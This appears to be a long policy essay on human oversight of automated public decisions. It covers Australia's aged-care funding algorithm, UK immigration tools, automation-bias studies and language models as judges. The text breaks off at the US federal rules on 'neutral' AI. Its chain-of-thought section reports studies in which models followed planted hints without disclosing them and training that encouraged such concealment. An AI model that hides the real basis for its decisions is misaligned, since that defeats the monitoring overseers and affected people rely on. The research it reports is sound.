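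Two hypothetical applicants both need help with showering and cooking. One lives with a daughter who does most of it, and the other lives alone. The second layer can distinguish them because the form records how well each person's needs are met. If the daughter is about to move away and the form has no field for that, the assessor can type it into a free-text box, but the algorithm does not use that text. Officials told the Senate that these notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. The plan must fit within the funding level the algorithm has already set.

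HelloCare (2025) reports that the department calls the tool a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence. That is only partly true if "rule-based" means that nothing was learned from data. The third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights are normally estimated from past cases, and the department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments.

Support at Home rations care and does not use force. Nobody has to accept its services, and the state takes nothing from applicants it places on too low a level. But an older person who needs help to wash or cook may end up in hospital or a nursing home without it. At the end of June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and figures from earlier in the year showed that over 6,400 had died while waiting for funding, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human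 Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The algorithms did not create the whole queue, and these figures cannot show how many of those who died would have lived longer with care.

### Why the assessor may not change the result

An official called an assessment delegate legally makes the decision, but the Aged Care Rules 2025 set criteria for each level that leave the delegate no choice. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations in late October 2025 that if the algorithm produces level 5, the assessor must accept it. Assessors may depart from the output only to recommend residential care or short-term care, such as the end-of-life program.

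Guidance issued in May 2025 had allowed assessors to adjust the results. The software kept its override button after the rules changed, and anyone who uses it must give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides regularly and, as part of managing the assessment organisations' contracts, raise with them any that broke the new guidance. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first, but an organisation whose income depends on the contract has a reason to discourage its staff from overriding the results.

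At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, called the delegate "a point of check and balance" who confirms that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. The delegate can therefore catch a wrong answer in the form, but can do nothing about an unsuitable result if the answers are right.

The department removed discretion for the sake of consistency. Greg Pugh, who heads its home-support division, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 about 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages were approved at the highest of the old levels, but in some jurisdictions as many as 60 per cent were. This is a serious argument, since need is unlikely to vary that much between regions. Pugh also cited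 A$4 billion in unspent funds as evidence that some people had received more than they needed. This evidence is weaker, because people may leave money unspent when they cannot find a provider. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, has since blamed underspending in the new system on providers' limited capacity.

The government also removed the override without the evidence that its own reviewers had thought necessary. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial from April 2023 and asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before money depended on it. The possibility that a person would still make the final decision was important to its opinion,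 and its remit did not cover whether the algorithm could replace that person. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove the override.

The algorithm's target is also open to doubt, because it was based on experts' estimates of how much support a person with given answers would need. At best it can reproduce those estimates, and experts disagree. Developers could instead have assessed a large number of people, recorded the care they went on to receive and checked whether it served them well, but Hindustan Times reports that there is no public evidence of such a study. Lynda Henderson, who helped to design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

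### What the Ombudsman found and did not test

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in April 2026. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Anderson had already warned, in his report on Mr D's complaint about the Department of Home Affairs, that agencies must be willing to consider that an automated output could be wrong, but aged care assessors had to accept the output even if they were sure it was wrong.

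Anderson reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his finding that the department had not understood, and might still not understand, key parts of the legal framework it created. The department had pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. But EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

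He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining and reviewing automated decisions and the other on having a body to audit them. He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, in October 2025, a departmental official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The Rules contained the first two layers but left out the equations in the third.

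The two descriptions are compatible, because the official was describing how the algorithm was built and Anderson was describing what the public could find out about it. The algorithm was opaque because its details were secret, a problem that disclosure can fix. On 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before Anderson's report, the department published information about the classification algorithm. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce an assessment result from it. This is a good test of disclosure, because experts need to repeat the calculation to tell a family where it went wrong.

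Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often people received the wrong level. He reported complaints, including one from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to the French outlet SocialMag. Press reports that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate therefore rest on complaints and professional opinion rather than a measured error rate. Anderson's findings show that the department lacked adequate grounds for confidence in the system, and he called for an independent clinical evaluation.

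### The assessors' share of the blame

When newspapers reported on unsuitable results, the department replied that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice in the IAT first". Pugh told the Senate that the tool is only as strong as the information entered into it. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* read the department's reply as an accusation against assessors. The words are milder than that, but they do direct attention to the input. (Blame often falls on the person nearest to a machine, even when that person had little control over it.)

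Some wrong results surely begin with wrong answers. An assessor on the phone may miss an unsteady walk, and Taylor Fry found that assessors seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial. But Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, pointed out that the output may be entirely wrong even when the answers are right. The department chose to leave the free-text notes out of the calculation. It is also partly responsible for any poor input. Anderson found that it had neither enforced its contractors' quality controls nor checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

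### Review afterwards or override at the assessment

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department for a review. By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests under the new law and finalised 606 of them, according to Aged Care Guide. It had received only 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Among the finalised cases, it changed the decision in 132 and upheld it in 92, while most of the others were withdrawn or had no legal standing. The department therefore changed about 59 per cent of the decisions it either upheld or changed. This suggests that mistakes are not rare among people who ask for a review, but the figure cannot be applied to everyone, because those people are more likely than others to have a wrong result.

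Since July 2026, assessors who believe a result is wrong have been able to refer it to the department. Anderson doubted this was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger review route for some decisions, and it expects a route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. Anderson wanted the law changed so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, one of ten, without accepting it.

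In November a Senate committee went further. Its interim report made 19 recommendations and called for immediate legislation to allow a human override at the point of assessment. The committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) had also listed flaws in the tool, along with waiting times and co-payments, among the features of the program that too often speed up people's decline.

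For someone whose health is failing, the committee's proposal is better than a later review. An assessor who has just spent three hours with the person could correct the result that day, while a review requires the person to learn that the result is wrong, write to the department and wait. But the proposal would bring back some of the inconsistency that Pugh described. The department could limit this by requiring a short reason for each override and comparing how often different assessors use it. If one region overrode 5 per cent of results and another 40 per cent, officials could read a sample of files from both to find out whether the assessors or the algorithm was at fault.

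### Recommendations in British immigration enforcement

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to inform decisions that can lead to detention or removal. The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and impact assessments for the tool after a long freedom of information dispute, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Immigration enforcement had used the tool widely since about 2019–20.

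IPIC processes personal data that the Home Office holds about migrants, including biometric data, ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions, according to the documents. It uses these data to recommend people to officials for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The documents do not show how much each item counts, or whether ethnicity affects recommendations. The Home Office refused to release more detail, partly because people might use it to get around immigration controls.

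An official can accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the case is up to date on other systems. Rejecting one requires ticking boxes to give the reasons and writing an explanation. Suppose each explanation takes five minutes and the official has 60 recommendations to get through in a day. Rejecting 12 would take an hour, while accepting them would take almost no time. The official might still reject a recommendation that is plainly wrong, but would have a reason to accept a doubtful one.

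Asking officials for reasons is sensible, because the reasons let managers learn where the tool fails. But the Home Office asks only officials who disagree with a recommendation. It could also require a short reason for accepting one, at least in cases that may lead to detention, so that officials would have to look at the file either way.

The Home Office does not specifically tell migrants that the tool has processed their case. Someone whose record contains another person's conviction might learn of the enforcement action but not that the conviction had helped to single them out. Their lawyer could still contest the action, but would have no reason to ask what data the tool had used.

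The Home Office replied that IPIC applies rules and does not learn from data, that it helps staff to prioritise work, and that officials review every recommendation individually. The last claim is hard to assess. The Home Office could support it by publishing how often officials reject recommendations and how long they spend on each, though a low rejection rate could mean either that the tool is good or that officials are not checking the recommendations.

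An earlier Home Office tool also left the final decision to officials. From 2015 it sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, and officials gave red applications more scrutiny. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, challenged it in court. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own results, because refusals counted against later applicants from the same country. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a hearing, so no court ruled on the allegations. It did not accept them, but it promised to redesign the process.

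The benefits department has relied on human review in the same way. By 2024 it was using a machine-learning model to select which claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The department's own fairness analysis, which the legal charity Public Law Project obtained, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department defended the model partly by arguing that a person always made the final decision. That defence works only if the person notices when the model has selected the wrong claimant.

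### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, half of them with an automated aid. The students knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the instruments never were. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Students in a simulator have less training and less at stake than officials, but the result shows that people with access to the right information can still make mistakes if they stop looking at it.

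Training and experience only partly protect people from following wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

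Experiments closer to government work have found less deference to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three studies in the Netherlands in which participants chose which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Each participant saw a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the studies, the last of which involved 1,345 civil servants. They may still have followed bad advice from either source.

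In the second study, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or an expert. If officials overrule a score for people they sympathise with and accept it for everyone else, their oversight adds another bias to any the software already has. Virginia's judges did something similar when they were more lenient with high-risk white defendants than with high-risk black ones. The civil servants in the third study did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, made them more alert to discrimination.

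The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect see a risk score before deciding whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong without anyone realising. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records.

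These findings are fairly consistent if oversight depends on the conditions of the work. The Allegheny staff had their own information and used the score as one part of a judgement they already knew how to make. The students and radiologists worked through a series of cases with an aid that was usually right, which is closer to the position of an official clearing a queue of recommendations.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

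Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, doubts that agencies should rely on such oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm themselves, because they make flawed tools seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the staff who use the tools.

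An earlier experiment supports his doubts. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked more than 500 online participants to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and were poor at judging both their own accuracy and the score's. They also tended to adjust the predicted risk upward for black defendants and downward for white ones. The participants were members of the public, not judges, so the size of the effect may be different in court.

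Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than remove the human and trust the software. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool. If no arrangement of people and software performs well enough, the agency should not use the algorithm for that decision.

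This objection is strong against the Home Office's reply, which treats having an official involved as a safeguard but gives no evidence of how often officials catch errors. It is weaker against letting Australian assessors override the algorithm, because they already meet the applicant and know things the algorithm ignores, much like the staff in Allegheny County. An override would be dangerous mainly if the department used it as a reason not to test the algorithm.

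### What oversight requires in practice

An official who is supposed to correct a machine first needs the authority to do it. Australian delegates lack this authority, so training would not let them fix a wrong funding level. Officials need to be able to change the result themselves when they first see it, because referring the case to someone else leaves the applicant waiting.

The official also needs time to read the file, and needs information that did not come from the software. A caseworker who sees only a recommendation and the data behind it can check whether the two are consistent, but cannot tell if the data describe the wrong person. Seeing which facts led to the recommendation would help. Talking to the person affected would often help more, but that person must first know that a tool was involved.

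Officials must also be able to disagree with the output without facing extra work or pressure. Requiring a written explanation only from those who disagree discourages dissent a little, and pressure from a contract manager may discourage it more. Managers who judge staff by the number of cases they close can have the same effect, even if they never mention the software.

An agency can test whether these conditions hold by secretly adding files with known errors to the normal workload and stopping any action on them before it affects a real person. If officials correct 45 of 50 planted errors, the agency has some evidence for its claim that people are in control. If they correct 10, it should fix the working conditions or stop using the tool for those decisions. It should also plant files in which the software is right, because an official who rejects everything would also catch every error.

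## Language models as judges: whether the written reasons are the real ones

Unlike the risk scores and funding levels in the earlier cases, a language model's recommendation can come with written reasons, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. Lawyers have long had the same doubt about the reasons judges give in their opinions. Researchers have now given judges and a language model the same case to decide.

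### One appeal decided by judges and by GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide an appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The appeal was slightly altered from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Versions of it differed in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and, independently, in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, an earlier ruling on the same point of law. The four versions were otherwise identical, so comparing them shows how much each factor affected the decision. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant to the appeal, whereas precedent ought to count.

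*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports that precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, who had 55 minutes with the case, while the rates at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The law professors in a survey had predicted the opposite. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law schools did the same.

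To make the model behave more like a judge, Posner and Saran asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited.

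The finding about human judges is less secure than the contrast makes it seem. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, and the precedent was weak. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) later gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. In both experiments, the law constrained judges less than lawyers tend to assume.

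In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described another comparison, in which human judges and models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

### More consistent law or missing discretion

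These results can be read as a case for the model, because a defendant should not lose an appeal for being unlikeable, and cases with the same facts should get the same result. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) makes a similar claim about sentencing, reporting that every model it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. It treats that average as a conservative stand-in for the correct sentence. But if most judges are too harsh on one group, their average is too harsh as well, and a model that stays close to it will look accurate.

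Posner draws a different lesson from the model's resemblance to students, asking in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If experienced judges are better at the job, they may depart from strict law because they can see when a rule would produce an unjust result. Posner said that in a close case that could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

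The war crimes appeal does little to support that kind of discretion, because the judges never admitted to using it. The argument for discretion is stronger where the law openly grants it. Suppose a statute lets officials allow a person to stay if removal would cause exceptional hardship. A model that treated a sick child as legally irrelevant would be misapplying the statute, even if it did so consistently.

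Nor are models always unmoved by sympathy. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) had models play jurors with varied backgrounds in controversial criminal cases. Early impressions stuck, and the simulated jurors' ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, a small study, found that models favoured virtuous victims more than people do, although a person's prestigious job or employer swayed them less. GPT-4o's strictness in one appeal is therefore weak evidence about another model, or about a task such as judging whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. (The values that a developer trains into a model may also affect the result.)

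### What courts let models do

In the American examples, judges mostly use models as assistants. A Washington Post article quoted by the law blogger Althouse (2026) reports that more than 60 per cent of judges in one survey had used AI in their work, though Althouse wonders how the question was worded. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses a tool to write chronologies that took his clerks up to an hour. Another federal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He disclosed this in his opinion, though the point did not decide the case. In Britain, Lord Justice Birss said in 2023 that he had used generative AI to help draft opinions (Avery, 2026).

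The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) cites a review by Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, which found that courts already use AI for both judicial and administrative tasks. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026) describe AI use in the American judiciary as coming more from local experiments than from instructions from the top. Some judges disapprove of this use. In February 2026, the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina listed a report that a federal appeals court had used a footnote to criticize a trial judge's use of AI.

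In private arbitration, the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for resolving disputes, and Posner thinks AI may gain ground there before it does in the courts. Datzov (2024) writes in *AI Jurisprudence* that numerous courts around the world have begun adopting automated adjudicators and judicial "employees". But a model can influence a case without filling either role. If it writes the chronology and leaves out an event, the judge may never consider that event.

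### Why the computation contains no stated reason

Suppose a ministry gives a language model an asylum file and asks for a decision with reasons. The software splits the file into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of calculation. Each layer combines information from different tokens and multiplies it by weights, which are numbers fixed during training. The software then calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

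A large model has billions of weights, and nobody can read a rule about asylum, or a reason for refusing it, from any single one. Amsterdam's Smart Check, by contrast, had 15 features, and an official could plot the curve for each.

The model's internal units are hard to interpret too. A model represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units, and each unit helps represent many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. The same unit might be active for a place name, a date in a legal document and an expression of doubt. If it is active while the model processes an asylum file, its activity alone does not show which of the three mattered.

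The same process also produces the written reasons. If the model writes "refused" before it explains why, the explanation cannot have caused the refusal. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The software then calculates the verdict partly from that text, so the reasoning can affect it. But the file is still part of the input, and a fact in it can influence the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

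Language models have learned to write legal reasons from published opinions. Posner calls these opinions the "official story" of law, since judges do not always publish their actual reasons for a decision. A model trained on them can reproduce the way judges justify decisions without learning how they make them.

### Testing an explanation with an irrelevant cue

Suppose a man tells asylum interviewers that police beat him after an opposition meeting, but gives the date as 3 May in one interview and 5 May in another. An officer has also written in his file that people from his region usually invent their claims. The ministry's model refuses him and gives the conflicting dates as the reason. When a tester deletes the officer's note and runs the file again, the model accepts the claim and treats the dates as an ordinary slip of memory. The note led to the refusal, but the man's letter mentions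 only the dates. Even if he found a hospital record proving that the beating happened on 3 May, the model might still refuse him because of the note.

Testing one file proves little, because a model can give different answers to the same text. The tester could take 100 files that the model accepts and add the note to each. Suppose the model refuses 34 of them, compared with 4 when the tester reruns the files unchanged. The note accounts for about 30 refusals. If only 6 of the 34 refusal letters mention it, the disclosure rate is about 18 per cent.

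Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2025, using exam questions instead of asylum files. They added one of six kinds of hint to each question and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a thorough-looking explanation is not evidence that the model has given its real reasons.

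Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Hints changed an answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his criterion for acknowledgement was broader and that the model itself may have changed.

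No single percentage can describe how faithful language models are, because the result depends heavily on how researchers count. One of Young's hints was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. A method that began by searching for key phrases found acknowledgement of this hint in 97.3 per cent of the affected cases. The figure was 53.9 per cent when a language model instead judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

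Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. If a ministry sent the man only the final answer, he could miss an influence that was stated in the reasoning.

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a model has to work out what a hint means, it must do so in its written reasoning, where a reader can see it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the hint simply gave an answer, every model chose that answer more often than it did without the hint, and many often failed to disclose that they had followed it. GPT-5.5 was the worst, following the hint without disclosing it at a rate 38 percentage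 points above the baseline. When the models had to calculate the answer from the hint, this rate fell close to the baseline for most of them.

This result is reassuring about elaborate schemes, which need a lot of working out, but much less so about asylum decisions. A nationality or a hostile note can influence a decision without any calculation, so it is more like the simple hints that models often failed to mention.

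### Whether leaving something out makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since a short text cannot describe everything in a calculation spread over a whole network. They replaced the reasoning with three dots in cases where it had failed the hint test. In many settings this changed the answer more than 20 per cent of the time, so the reasoning had affected the result even though it never mentioned the hint.

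They also had three small models answer the same questions many times. With the professor hint, one had nearly a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. The models rarely mentioned hints hidden in data tags or visual marks, however many times they answered.

The distinction matters to researchers who want to know whether the written reasoning affects the decision, but it doesn't help the asylum seeker much, because he gets one letter, not 16. The conflicting dates may have affected the decision, but if he would have won without the officer's note, the letter has left out the reason he most needed to challenge.

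Training may encourage these omissions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, 75 per cent of which were correct. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the wrong hints too, and its written reasoning seldom mentioned them. Four altered training methods made the reasoning mention the hints much more often. If a ministry trained a model to match past asylum decisions, and nationality predicted those decisions well, the model could likewise rely on nationality without mentioning it, because training would reward only the match.

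### Whether the verdict depends on the law it cites

The tests so far added something irrelevant and checked whether the written reasons mentioned it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, instead changed the law that the model was supposed to apply. They gave seven models the facts of human rights cases and asked, for example, whether the state had violated the right to private life, then asked about the ban on torture with the same facts. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, the answer should usually change from yes to no.

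Across four sets of legal tasks, the models named the correct legal authority in 66.7 to 100 per cent of answers. But in the human rights cases and a similar set from the U.S. Supreme Court, swapping the authority changed the verdict only 30 to 76.7 per cent of the time. Some unchanged verdicts were right, since a state can violate both articles or neither. Each comparison also used only 30 cases.

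In a control test, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered the verdict in 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of the human rights cases, depending on the model. A person's freedom should not depend on how an official phrases the question, and no one could tell from the written reasons that the wording had affected the verdict.

A model's written reasons can also be legally wrong, whether or not they reflect how it reached its verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board and found that they tended to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions. A lawyer can catch these errors by looking up the provisions, but looking up a real provision does not show whether the verdict depended on it.

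### What the available remedies can find

Feature-importance methods score each word or passage by its effect on the output. One such method is to blank out a passage and measure how far the probability of refusal falls. If blanking out the officer's note lowers it from 80 to 35 per cent, and blanking out the dates lowers it only to 75, the tester has reason to examine the note. The scores do not show why the note mattered, and a file with passages missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

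Lawyers may disagree with the passages that such methods select as a model's reasons, as *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports for models that classify the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. This disagreement does not prove that the methods failed, because a model may have relied on a passage that a lawyer would ignore. An appeal court would want to know if it had.

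Changing one fact and rerunning the case is easier to understand. It works best for a fact that should make no difference, like the officer's note. Nationality is harder to test, because changing it also changes the dangers the man would face at home, and his file would still be full of towns and police units from the original country.

The method can also miss reasons that are each sufficient. Suppose the model would refuse the man because of his dates alone, and would also refuse him just because he has no travel documents. Correcting either problem leaves the refusal in place, so neither seems to matter. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) found that explanations of refused requests can fail in this way even when the rules are completely open. A notice can give a true reason that doesn't help the applicant, because fixing that problem alone would not have changed the result. To find such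 reasons, the tester would have to change facts in combination, and 20 facts with two possible values each have more than a million combinations.

A third approach is to read the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it produces partway through the calculation. One technique, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to those numbers to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens to find traces of a hint inside models whose written reasoning never mentioned it.

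Sadhu and colleagues used similar methods to track how the verdict formed, sentence by sentence. In the cases they analysed, the models named the legal authority before the internal verdict settled. This counts against the idea that a model picks a winner first and then finds a law to cite. However, the instructions required the models to name an authority, and they usually did so in their first sentence, so the order does not show that the law influenced the verdict.

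Finding a concept inside a model shows that the information is there, but the verdict may not depend on it. To test that, a researcher has to alter the model's internal numbers and see whether the verdict changes, which Sadhu and colleagues did not do. The work requires access to the model's weights, which companies often keep secret, so an applicant's lawyer could be unable to examine the model, just as Loomis could not examine the COMPAS formula. For a tribunal today, rerunning the case is usually the most practical of these checks.

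### Judges who do not give their real reasons

The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study would have failed the test that researchers set for language models, because the defendant's character affected their decisions but their written reasons did not mention it. They wrote about policy and the precedent, though the precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions. The law professor Courtney Cox adds that judges often struggle to explain themselves when they are unsure what they ought to do (Frazier and Cox (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Disqualifying decision-makers for giving unfaithful reasons would therefore disqualify many judges too.

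Courts have safeguards that work without knowing a judge's motives, though some help more than others. Nobody can cross-examine the judge about the decision, but cross-examining witnesses lets the parties correct the evidence before the judge decides. At a hearing, the asylum seeker could explain the two dates, and his lawyer could question the officer who wrote the note. The ministry could hold that hearing whether a judge or a model then decided the case, although it would save less money.

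An appeal court checks whether the stated reasons are good enough in law, so it can miss a hidden motive if the judge has written a sound opinion. Appeals still help because other people look at the case, and they may not share the first judge's prejudice. They help less if the ministry uses a model to draft refusals and the appeal court uses the same model to summarise appeals, because a note that skewed the draft may well skew the summary too.

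A court's published reasons can affect later cases even when they were not the real reasons. If a court rules that a two-day discrepancy is too small to defeat an asylum claim, the next applicant's lawyer can cite the ruling, and the court must follow it or explain why the new case is different. A model's refusal letter does not affect its next decision unless someone includes the letter in the model's input. Precedent therefore gives the losing side something to argue with, but GPT-4o followed the precedent in the war crimes appeal more closely than the judges did, so precedent may control judges less firmly than lawyers believe.

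One clear advantage of models is that a tester can run the same case again. A judge can't forget a case and decide it afresh with one sentence removed from the file. Spamann and Klöhn needed 31 judges to detect the effect of sympathy, and even then they could not tell which judges it had swayed. With a model, a tester can test whether the officer's note affected this particular man's refusal by running his file 50 times with the note and 50 times without it. His lawyer could use the result on appeal if the ministry has kept the exact version of the model and lets the lawyer run it.

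## Who chooses the values: American federal rules on neutral AI

A language model that drafts immigration decisions has to weigh an applicant's hardship against strict enforcement, even where no statute sets how much each should count. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Since then, companies and agencies have argued over what neutrality means, and the defence department has fought one developer in court over who may limit the use of the developer's model.

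### What the order and the guidance require

The AGORA text of *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) sets out two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into the answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

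A company can therefore keep an ideological judgement in its model if it discloses that judgement. The order lets vendors do this by showing the agency such documents as the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's question. It also tells the budget office to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights.

The budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025. It told agencies to ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, instructions for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that needs more assurance can also ask how the company trained the model, what the model's filters block, how it scored on tests of political bias, and whether the company changed it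 to comply with a foreign government's regulations.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency must be able to end the contract, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model. The guidance does not bind national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

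The disclosures go to the agency, and the guidance does not require the agency to share them with the people whose cases the model affects. An official could therefore know that a model tends to favour strict enforcement without a woman whose visa it helps to cancel knowing this.

### How agencies have applied the principles

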